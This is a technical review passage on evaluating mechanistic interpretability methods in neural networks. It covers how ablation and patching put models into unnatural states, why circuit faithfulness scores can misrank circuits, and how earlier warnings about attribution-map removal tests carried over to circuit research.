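Patches often take a model into unusual states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three popular methods: patching along the average difference between two groups of inputs, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. It compared the activations after each intervention with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which measures how much one cloud of points would have to move to match another. All three methods produced activations further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other, even where the model's answers were highly accurate. A correct answer therefore does not show that the internal state was normal. But the distance alone does not show that an explanation is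 wrong, since some departures from normal may not affect later computation.

### Circuits in an altered context

While a patch along one direction leaves most of the model alone, a test of a whole circuit overwrites nearly everything outside it, so the circuit's components may receive very different inputs from usual. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion and ask whether it can make a faithfulness score favour the worse of two circuits.

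They compare circuits of equal size, so that neither has an advantage from keeping more of the model, and give each circuit two scores. The faithfulness score uses 100 prompts and measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's:

$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{model}} \,\|\, p_{S})\big].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ, so a higher $F$ is better. $F$ is judged against $Q$, the share of answers to 100 other prompts on which the circuit agrees with the full model, even when the model is wrong. For the greater-than task, $Q$ is instead the share of completions that name a later year. To measure $Q$, Geng and colleagues always resample the activations outside the circuit, three times per prompt. To measure $F$, they use resampling, means or zeros.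 They count a pair as misranked if one circuit has the higher $Q$ and the other has the higher $F$.

One experiment started from published circuits and replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of them with components from outside the circuit. This shows how the score behaves without any search algorithm. Another experiment compared circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a version of Subnetwork Probing that learns a mask over edges. The table gives the share of misranked pairs. The search methods' results combine the same four tasks, including predicting the letters of an acronym.

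| Circuits compared | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited, greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Edited, docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Edited, acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

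Under resampling, the score favoured the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs found by search, compared with at most 7.8% of the edited pairs. The score probably made fewer errors on the edited pairs because those circuits differed more in quality. On the indirect-object task, their average agreement with the model ranged from 99% after one swap to 48% after the largest edits, and such differences are easy to detect.

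The jump on the greater-than task, from 4.4% to 53.4%, is partly a result of the design. The zero-ablation score is compared with a $Q$ measured by resampling, so the comparison reflects disagreement between the two ablations as well as errors in the score. If Geng and colleagues had measured $Q$ with zeros, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method.

Stronger evidence against zero ablation comes from InterpBench, a collection of small, partly artificial transformers with known circuits. Geng and colleagues edited ten of these circuits and compared each edited version with the original. In one model, zero ablation gave an edited circuit a better score than the known one in 71.7% of the comparisons, even though the better-scoring edited circuits had a rate of agreement with the model's answers that was 61 percentage points lower. With resampling, edited circuits wrongly scored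 better in 1.1% of the comparisons for that model and in at most 9.3% for any of the ten.

### What the misrankings measure

Even when both scores use resampling, they measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The first circuit's probabilities are close to the model's, with a divergence of about 0.001, but its most likely name is different. The second has the same most likely name as the model, but its divergence is about 1.57. On this prompt, $Q$ favours the second circuit and $F$ favours the first, which does not seem to be a fault in $F$.

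Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in probability can reverse an answer. They repeated the comparison with two other scores, one based on differences in logits and the other on differences in probabilities. For the circuits found by search on the four tasks, the overall misranking rate under resampling was 18.0% with the divergence, 16.4% with logits and 17.6% with probabilities. The problem is therefore not limited to the divergence, but the other two scores, like the divergence, measure how confident a circuit is, while $Q$ only counts answers.

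Most of the misranked circuits were also nearly equal in quality. In half of the 959 misranked pairs behind the 18.0%, the gap in $Q$ was at most 0.67 percentage points. On tasks with one answer per prompt, $Q$ is computed from 300 answers, so a gap of that size is a difference of two answers, which a new set of test prompts could easily reverse. The gap reached 5 points in 36 of the pairs, or fewer than 1% of the 5,316 pairs compared. Because 30 circuits form 435 pairs, one unusual circuit can affect many of them. Gaps of at least 5 points were more common with zeros, occurring in 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs, though those pairs again involve two different ablations.

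Another limit of $Q$ is that it is itself measured in an altered context. A circuit with a high $Q$ gives the model's answers when the activations around it come from other prompts, but it may still work differently from the intact model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the score can favour a circuit that reproduces less of the model's behaviour.

### Restoring part of the original context

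To test whether context distortion causes the misrankings, Geng and colleagues restored some of the intact model's signals. They selected 100 misranked pairs from the circuits found by search. For each pair, they grouped the connections outside the circuits by the component that receives them and restored the original signals in a random selection of groups, leaving the circuits unchanged. They tried ten selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A pair counted as repaired if a selection made the score favour the circuit with the higher $Q$ on both sets of prompts.

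They repaired 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. At the 5% level they repaired 60, and in a typical one of these they restored the signals to a single component through 17 connections. The resampling result suggests that a natural activation can still disrupt a circuit if it comes from the wrong prompt, as the broken combinations of activations did in the earlier examples.

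The 96% applies only to the pairs that Geng and colleagues selected, which the score misranked on both sets of prompts and whose $Q$ differed by at least half a point. This selection excludes the pairs closest to a tie and makes the remaining cases more worth explaining, but it leaves out many of the misrankings in the table.

A more serious problem is that restoring signals brings both circuits closer to the full model. If the tester restored every signal outside them, both would reproduce the model and their scores would tie. After a large restoration, the two scores may be so close that small effects determine their order, and each case had up to 50 chances to produce the desired order. Success on the second set of prompts rules out a result peculiar to the first set, but a selection of signals that happens to give one circuit the better score may well do so on similar prompts too.

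The repairs at the 5% level are less open to this objection, because most of the ablation remains in place. The level's name is a little misleading, though, since ten groups typically made up 80% of the total, so a single group was about 8%. That group may also have been one that strongly affects the answer. The restored signals can also supply information that the circuit would not have computed.

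Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls or test whether the location of the restored signals matters. A useful control would apply the same search to pairs that the score ranks correctly. If 50 attempts could reverse most of those rankings too, the repairs would mainly show that the order of two similar circuits is easy to change. If they reversed few, the case for context distortion would be much stronger.

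## Which warnings about removal metrics reached circuit research

Context distortion resembles the older off-distribution objection to tests on images. Circuit researchers may have learned of the problem from that earlier work or run into it themselves. The difference matters because researchers in explainable AI, the field that produced attribution maps, also found less obvious problems, such as the shape of a mask containing information about the class. Circuit researchers could easily miss such a problem if they had to rediscover each one themselves.

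### What three papers cite

Reference lists give some evidence of which warnings reached circuit research. The table lists three later papers and shows which of seven earlier works each one cites. Two of the later papers, by Miller and colleagues and by Li and Janson, are about ablation in circuits. Song and colleagues wrote the third about ROAR, but they presented it at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal computations.

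| Earlier work | Miller and colleagues | Li and Janson | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues (region perturbation) | no | no | yes |
| Petsiuk and colleagues (RISE) | no | yes | no |
| Hooker and colleagues (ROAR) | no | yes | yes |
| Rong and colleagues (ROAD) | no | no | yes |
| Covert and colleagues (*Explaining by Removing*) | no | yes | no |
| Hase and colleagues (off-distribution inputs) | no | yes | no |
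| Jacovi and Goldberg (faithfulness) | yes | no | no |

Miller and colleagues warn that replacing components' values with zeros or noise can take a model far off-distribution. They credit this point to two circuit papers, by Zhang and Nanda and by Wang and colleagues, rather than to the earlier experiments on images. Li and Janson cite four of the six studies of removal, mostly in an appendix. They explain in the main text that the older literature is too large to review there, and that internal components raise new problems because their values often determine one another. The papers by Miller and colleagues and by Li and Janson are too few to represent circuit research, and a missing citation doesn't show that the researchers hadn't read the work.

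A paper can also cite a source without passing on its warning. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) defends head ablation by citing Jacovi and Goldberg for the argument that explanations based on ablation meet standards of faithfulness that correlations fail. This is hard to reconcile with their paper, which lists the assumptions behind erasing parts of the input, including the independence of those parts, without endorsing them. The defence also infers that if removing a head lowers performance, the head must have contributed causally. The drop does show that later components depended on the head's output in some way, but they may have depended only on the output staying near its usual level, like the constant 10 in the example of $(a-10) \times b$. The 2026 paper does list distribution shift as a caveat, and also that one component can have several unrelated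 roles.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, calls patching and ablation the "gold standard" for locating a behaviour in a model, and describes them as rigorously causal but computationally intensive. "Rigorously causal" is a fair description of a test that inserts one particular replacement for a component. But another replacement may have a different effect, so a claim about the component's role in the intact model needs further support.

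The field's history may explain some of the gaps. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, early studies of networks' internals came from separate communities, including language processing and computer vision. People often treated these studies as separate lines of research even when their questions were related and their techniques were similar.

### Seven warnings

The next table lists the main warnings from work on removing pixels and words, with examples of how circuit researchers have dealt with them. "Argued anew" means that circuit researchers made the same argument about activations, whether or not they knew the earlier version.

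| Warning | Treatment in circuit research | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Off-distribution states | Cited, argued anew, tested | Li and Janson cite Hooker and Hase; Geng and colleagues restore parts of the original context |
| Hidden choice of replacement value | Cited, argued anew, tested | Li and Janson trace the history; Miller and colleagues vary the value |
| Random controls | Tested | Shi and colleagues compare published circuits with random ones |
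| Redundancy | Argued anew, tested | Wang and colleagues define completeness; *Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for backups |
| Retraining | Cited, mostly rejected | Li and Janson fit constants and leave the weights alone |
| Leakage through the mask | Argued anew in part | Li and Janson discuss masks that vary with the input; Miller and colleagues leave the issue out |
| Disagreement between scores | Argued anew, tested | Miller and colleagues change the test; Geng and colleagues compare rankings |

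Circuit researchers have worked most on the warnings that a tester can check by rerunning the same model. The warnings about retraining and mask leakage are harder to apply to circuits, because both depend on what the tester removes and what a network can learn afterwards.

### Replacement values and deliberate contrasts

Most ablations have a counterpart that researchers had already used on inputs. Li and Janson trace the methods as follows.

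| Replacement | Example on inputs | Example on internal components |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Petsiuk and colleagues, 2018 | Olsson and colleagues, 2022 |
| Mean | Zeiler and Fergus, 2013 | Ghorbani and Zou, 2020 |
| Gaussian noise | Fong and Vedaldi, 2017 | Meng and colleagues, 2022 |
| Resampling | Breiman, 2001 | Redwood Research, 2022 |

This shows which use came first, but not that circuit researchers copied it. The problem is also older than deep learning. The earliest source Li and Janson cite for the off-distribution objection is a 2007 paper by Ishwaran on variable importance in decision trees and forests.

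In 2017, Zintgraf and colleagues used conditional filling, which replaces a pixel with values that fit the patch around it. Circuit research has a looser counterpart in matched prompts, which Li and Janson note serve a similar purpose.

They nevertheless doubt that the old form of the objection makes sense for internal components, where unnatural combinations are almost unavoidable. Their distinction between deletion and spoofing is more lenient than the old rule about unnatural states that do no harm. For example, if a component outputs whole numbers and later components only check whether its output is above 3, replacing 5 with 4.7 creates an unnatural state but changes nothing downstream. The distinction is stricter about natural activations, because it also counts the harm from one that comes from the wrong prompt.

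A stronger reason to treat circuits differently is that a corrupted prompt sets up a deliberate contrast. Changing "John" to "Bob" at one position in a prompt lets researchers ask which components respond to the repetition of a name. A grey square is supposed to represent absence, and few people want to know how a classifier tells a dog from a grey square. Hase and colleagues complained that importance scores depend on a replacement that people rarely mention, but that dependence is part of the question when the researcher states the contrast.

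The defence works only if the researcher states the contrast, which is why Miller and colleagues ask for precise descriptions of the procedure. Even when both prompts are natural, the test may not be, because it mixes activations from both in one run. Geng and colleagues found misrankings even when every replacement came from a real prompt. The contrast also doesn't depend on working inside the model. Someone testing an attribution map could ask an equally definite question by changing the same name in the input, or by replacing a dog's ear with a cat's. A well-chosen contrast is therefore a reason to prefer some replacements to others, for both inputs and activations, but it doesn't exempt circuits from the objection.

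### Controls, backups and signs

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes the random control in its description of ROAR. Circuit researchers similarly compare whole circuits with random circuits, but a result for a single head also needs a control.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines these ablations in GPT-2 small. Researchers often set one head's output to zero, measure the drop in performance, and report the heads that cause the largest drops. The paper instead selects heads on one set of data, checks them on another, and compares them with random heads and heads from the same layer.

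Both precautions are useful. If none of the model's 144 heads mattered and the measured effects were only noise, the largest would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above zero on average. Repeating the measurements on new data would reveal most such accidents. Heads from the same layer are a fairer comparison than heads from anywhere in the model, because ablations may generally do more damage in some layers than in others.

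The paper also reports that the result depends on which numbers the program sets to zero. In GPT-2 small, each head in a layer produces 64 numbers. A linear step then mixes the numbers from all 12 heads into the 768 that the layer adds to the residual stream. Zeroing a head's 64 numbers before this step removes that head, but zeroing 64 of the 768 numbers afterwards removes a small part of every head's contribution. The code for the two operations can look almost the same.

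Accuracy can also hide an ablation's effect. If a model is right only 2% of the time, no ablation can lower its accuracy by more than two percentage points. When accuracy is near 100%, an ablation can halve the margin between the right and wrong answers without changing which one scores higher. The paper therefore tests a copying task on which accuracy has room to change, alongside a task on which it is already at the floor. Tomsett and colleagues had found a similar limit with images, where removing pixels that count against a class could hardly raise a probability that was already above 0.99.

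Work on redundancy has progressed further with circuits than with images in one respect. Hooker and colleagues suggested recomputing the importance scores after each removal, which in ROAR requires training another network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* recomputes them with the original weights. The tester removes a primary set of heads $P$, such as the name movers, and measures how much the effect of ablating each remaining head $h$ grows, from $E(h)$ in the intact model to $E(h \mid P)$ with $P$ removed. The heads with the largest growth, $E(h \mid P) - E(h)$, are the likely backups.

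Suppose removing the name movers raises one head's effect from 0.05 to 0.60 and another's from 0.40 to 0.45. The first head is the better candidate for a backup because its effect rises more, although a ranking based on the intact model would put the second head first. On the indirect-object circuit, comparing effects before and after the removal scored 0.941 at identifying the known backup heads, compared with 0.665 for the best intact-model ranking (0.5 is chance). Adding the heads found this way to an incomplete circuit lowered its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Holding these heads fixed after the removal sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name, which suggests that they had been compensating for the loss.

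Negative scores complicate removal tests in both fields. Hooker and colleagues found that keeping the top pixels separated attribution methods less clearly than removing them. Cai and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, because some of the methods had converted negative scores to positive ones and others had not. The test therefore compared different removal orders as well as different maps. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark avoids this problem by using signed scores for one of its measures and absolute scores for the other.

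### Retraining after an ablation

Li and Janson cite ROAR with other methods that train a model to accept a neutral value in place of a missing feature. They acknowledge that such training can remove the false signals in a replacement, but object that retraining changes the model they want to explain.

Li and Janson want to know how much one particular model uses a component. They distinguish this from a common aim in statistics, which is to find out how much a variable contributes to the best possible prediction. That contribution is a property of the data, and training separate models on different subsets of the variables is a sensible way to measure it. Li and Janson cite Hooker and colleagues as also aiming to explain a specific model, although ROAR involves training new ones.

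The objection applies to attribution maps as well, so it can't be the whole reason for treating circuits differently. The two procedures also remove different things. ROAR deletes pixels from the data, so a new network can't use the information they held. Ablating a head leaves the prompt untouched. If a tester ablated the duplicate token heads and retrained the rest of GPT-2 small, the remaining heads could still read both occurrences of "John" and would probably learn to detect the repetition. High accuracy would then show only that a network can learn the task without those heads. If the tester instead retrained the circuit alone, success might show what its 26 heads can learn rather than what they did in the original model.

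Circuit researchers do make smaller adjustments after an ablation. Optimal ablation fits the constants that replace the ablated components, and the OpenAI study of weight-sparse models fitted a scale and a shift for the final logits. Methods for shrinking networks also replace blocks with trained constants, but their purpose is to produce a smaller network that works well, so it isn't a problem if a constant does some of what the block did.

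When the goal is an explanation, it matters whether a circuit's score comes from its components or from the constants fitted around it. A tester could check this by fitting the same kind of constants around random circuits of equal size. If the random circuits also performed well, the constants would be responsible for much of the score, while poor performance would be clearer evidence that the result depends on the proposed circuit's components.

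### Whether a mask can contain the answer

Rong and colleagues showed that the shape of the removed region can reveal an image's class. Circuits seem safe from this problem because researchers normally choose one circuit for a whole task, while an attribution map changes with every image. A mask that is the same for every input can't provide information about an image's class or, in a circuit, about the answer. Both mask terms in Rong and colleagues' formula are therefore zero, which leaves only the information in the remaining pixels or activations.

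Unlike a fixed mask, a mask that varies with the prompt can give the model information about the correct answer to each prompt. Suppose a model has two components, one that always favours "John" and one that always favours "Mary", and each name is the correct answer to half of the prompts. Neither component contains any information about the prompt. If the tester keeps the first component whenever the answer is "John" and the second whenever it is "Mary", the model is correct for every prompt. With a fixed mask that keeps only one component, it is correct for only half of them. The varying mask does better because the tester used the correct answer to choose which component to keep.

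Li and Janson raise a version of this concern about earlier methods that learn masks, without citing Rong and colleagues. In a 2021 method by De Cao and colleagues, masked words receive a learned replacement that differs for each text, so the replacement can contain information about the words it hides. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used a common replacement in 2022, but they trained a second model to decide what to mask. Its decisions depend on the values it may remove, so those values can still affect the output through the choice of mask. The second model also adds computation that the original model doesn't perform. Optimal ablation avoids both problems by using the same constants for every prompt.

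Circuits extracted from a single prompt deserve more suspicion. In *Sparse Transformer*, each story prompt had its own small set of neurons. With thousands of neurons to choose from, a search might find some that favour the target word whatever the prompt. Removing the set is a partial check, since it shows whether the intact model needed those neurons. A more direct check would be to run the same set on prompts with different answers. If it still produced the original target word, the answer would have come from the selection of neurons.

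Even the indirect-object circuit depends partly on the input. Wang and colleagues keep the previous token heads active only at the word after the repeated name's first occurrence. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", that word is "and". If the second "John" were "Mary", it would be "went". The tester therefore has to know which name is repeated to apply the mask, and identifying that name is a large part of what the circuit is supposed to do.

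The scores don't show how much this helps. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit did worse when its heads stayed active at every position, as we would expect if the choice of positions provided a clue. But the extra activity could also have interfered with the circuit in some other way, and the docstring circuit did better when its heads were active everywhere. A cleaner test would keep the previous token heads active after both names, so that the mask no longer showed which name was repeated.

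A fixed mask can still contain information about the task as a whole. A circuit search in GPT-2 small decides whether to keep each of 32,491 edges, which gives it enough choices to fit peculiarities of the prompts. For example, Drori found circuits that answered with the opposite of the second person's gender. The mask did not reveal the answer to any single prompt, but it had apparently selected a rule that worked only on the kind of prompt used in the search. Testing on new prompts of the same kind would not reveal this limitation.

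### Contact between the fields in 2026

Song and colleagues criticized ROAR at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. They found that blurring an attribution map usually improves its ROAR score. They argue that this matters to circuit researchers because attribution methods are now used in circuit analysis, checks on learned features and safety monitoring. If researchers choose an attribution method only by a biased score, the bias may carry over into their conclusions about mechanisms. Song and colleagues call for measures that assess information about the model's decisions more directly than a drop in accuracy does.

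Their experiments cover only images, and they acknowledge that the biases may take other forms in text or graphs. ROAR also bears less directly on circuits than their argument suggests. Researchers usually judge EAP and similar methods by ablating edges in the original model, so a bias in ROAR would matter mainly if researchers had used ROAR to choose the method. They might then have chosen badly, because Integrated Gradients did worse than random removal in the original ROAR study, yet EAP-IG, which borrows its gradient averaging, had the best average results in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

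The finding that random rectangles do more damage than scattered pixels may be more useful to circuit researchers than the finding about blur. Edges in a network have no spatial neighbours, but they can form connected routes. If a tester keeps 1% of the edges at random, the chance of keeping every edge of a given five-edge route is one in ten billion. A search algorithm that favours connected routes could therefore beat random edges partly because its circuits can pass a signal from input to output at all. Random circuits made of complete routes would be a harder control to beat, but Song and colleagues did not test this comparison.

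Other work from 2026 also connects the two fields. Madsen and colleagues draw on ROAR and on Jacovi and Goldberg for their rule that a removal should produce only states the model was trained to handle. ROAR's first author, Sara Hooker, also co-wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside*. That review connects arguments about attention as an explanation with the earlier debates over saliency maps (attribution maps of images), and proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms.

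The review discusses the implications of attribution faithfulness in its chapter on probing and the causal verification of circuits in a separate chapter. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to see whether it can recover some piece of information, such as a word's grammatical role. Probing closely resembles ROAR because both methods train a new classifier to find out what information is available. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the original network may never use it, just as a retrained image classifier may rely on a watermark that the original did not use. Ablation tests whether the original network's output depends on the activations, so the choice of replacement matters much more in circuit research than in probing.
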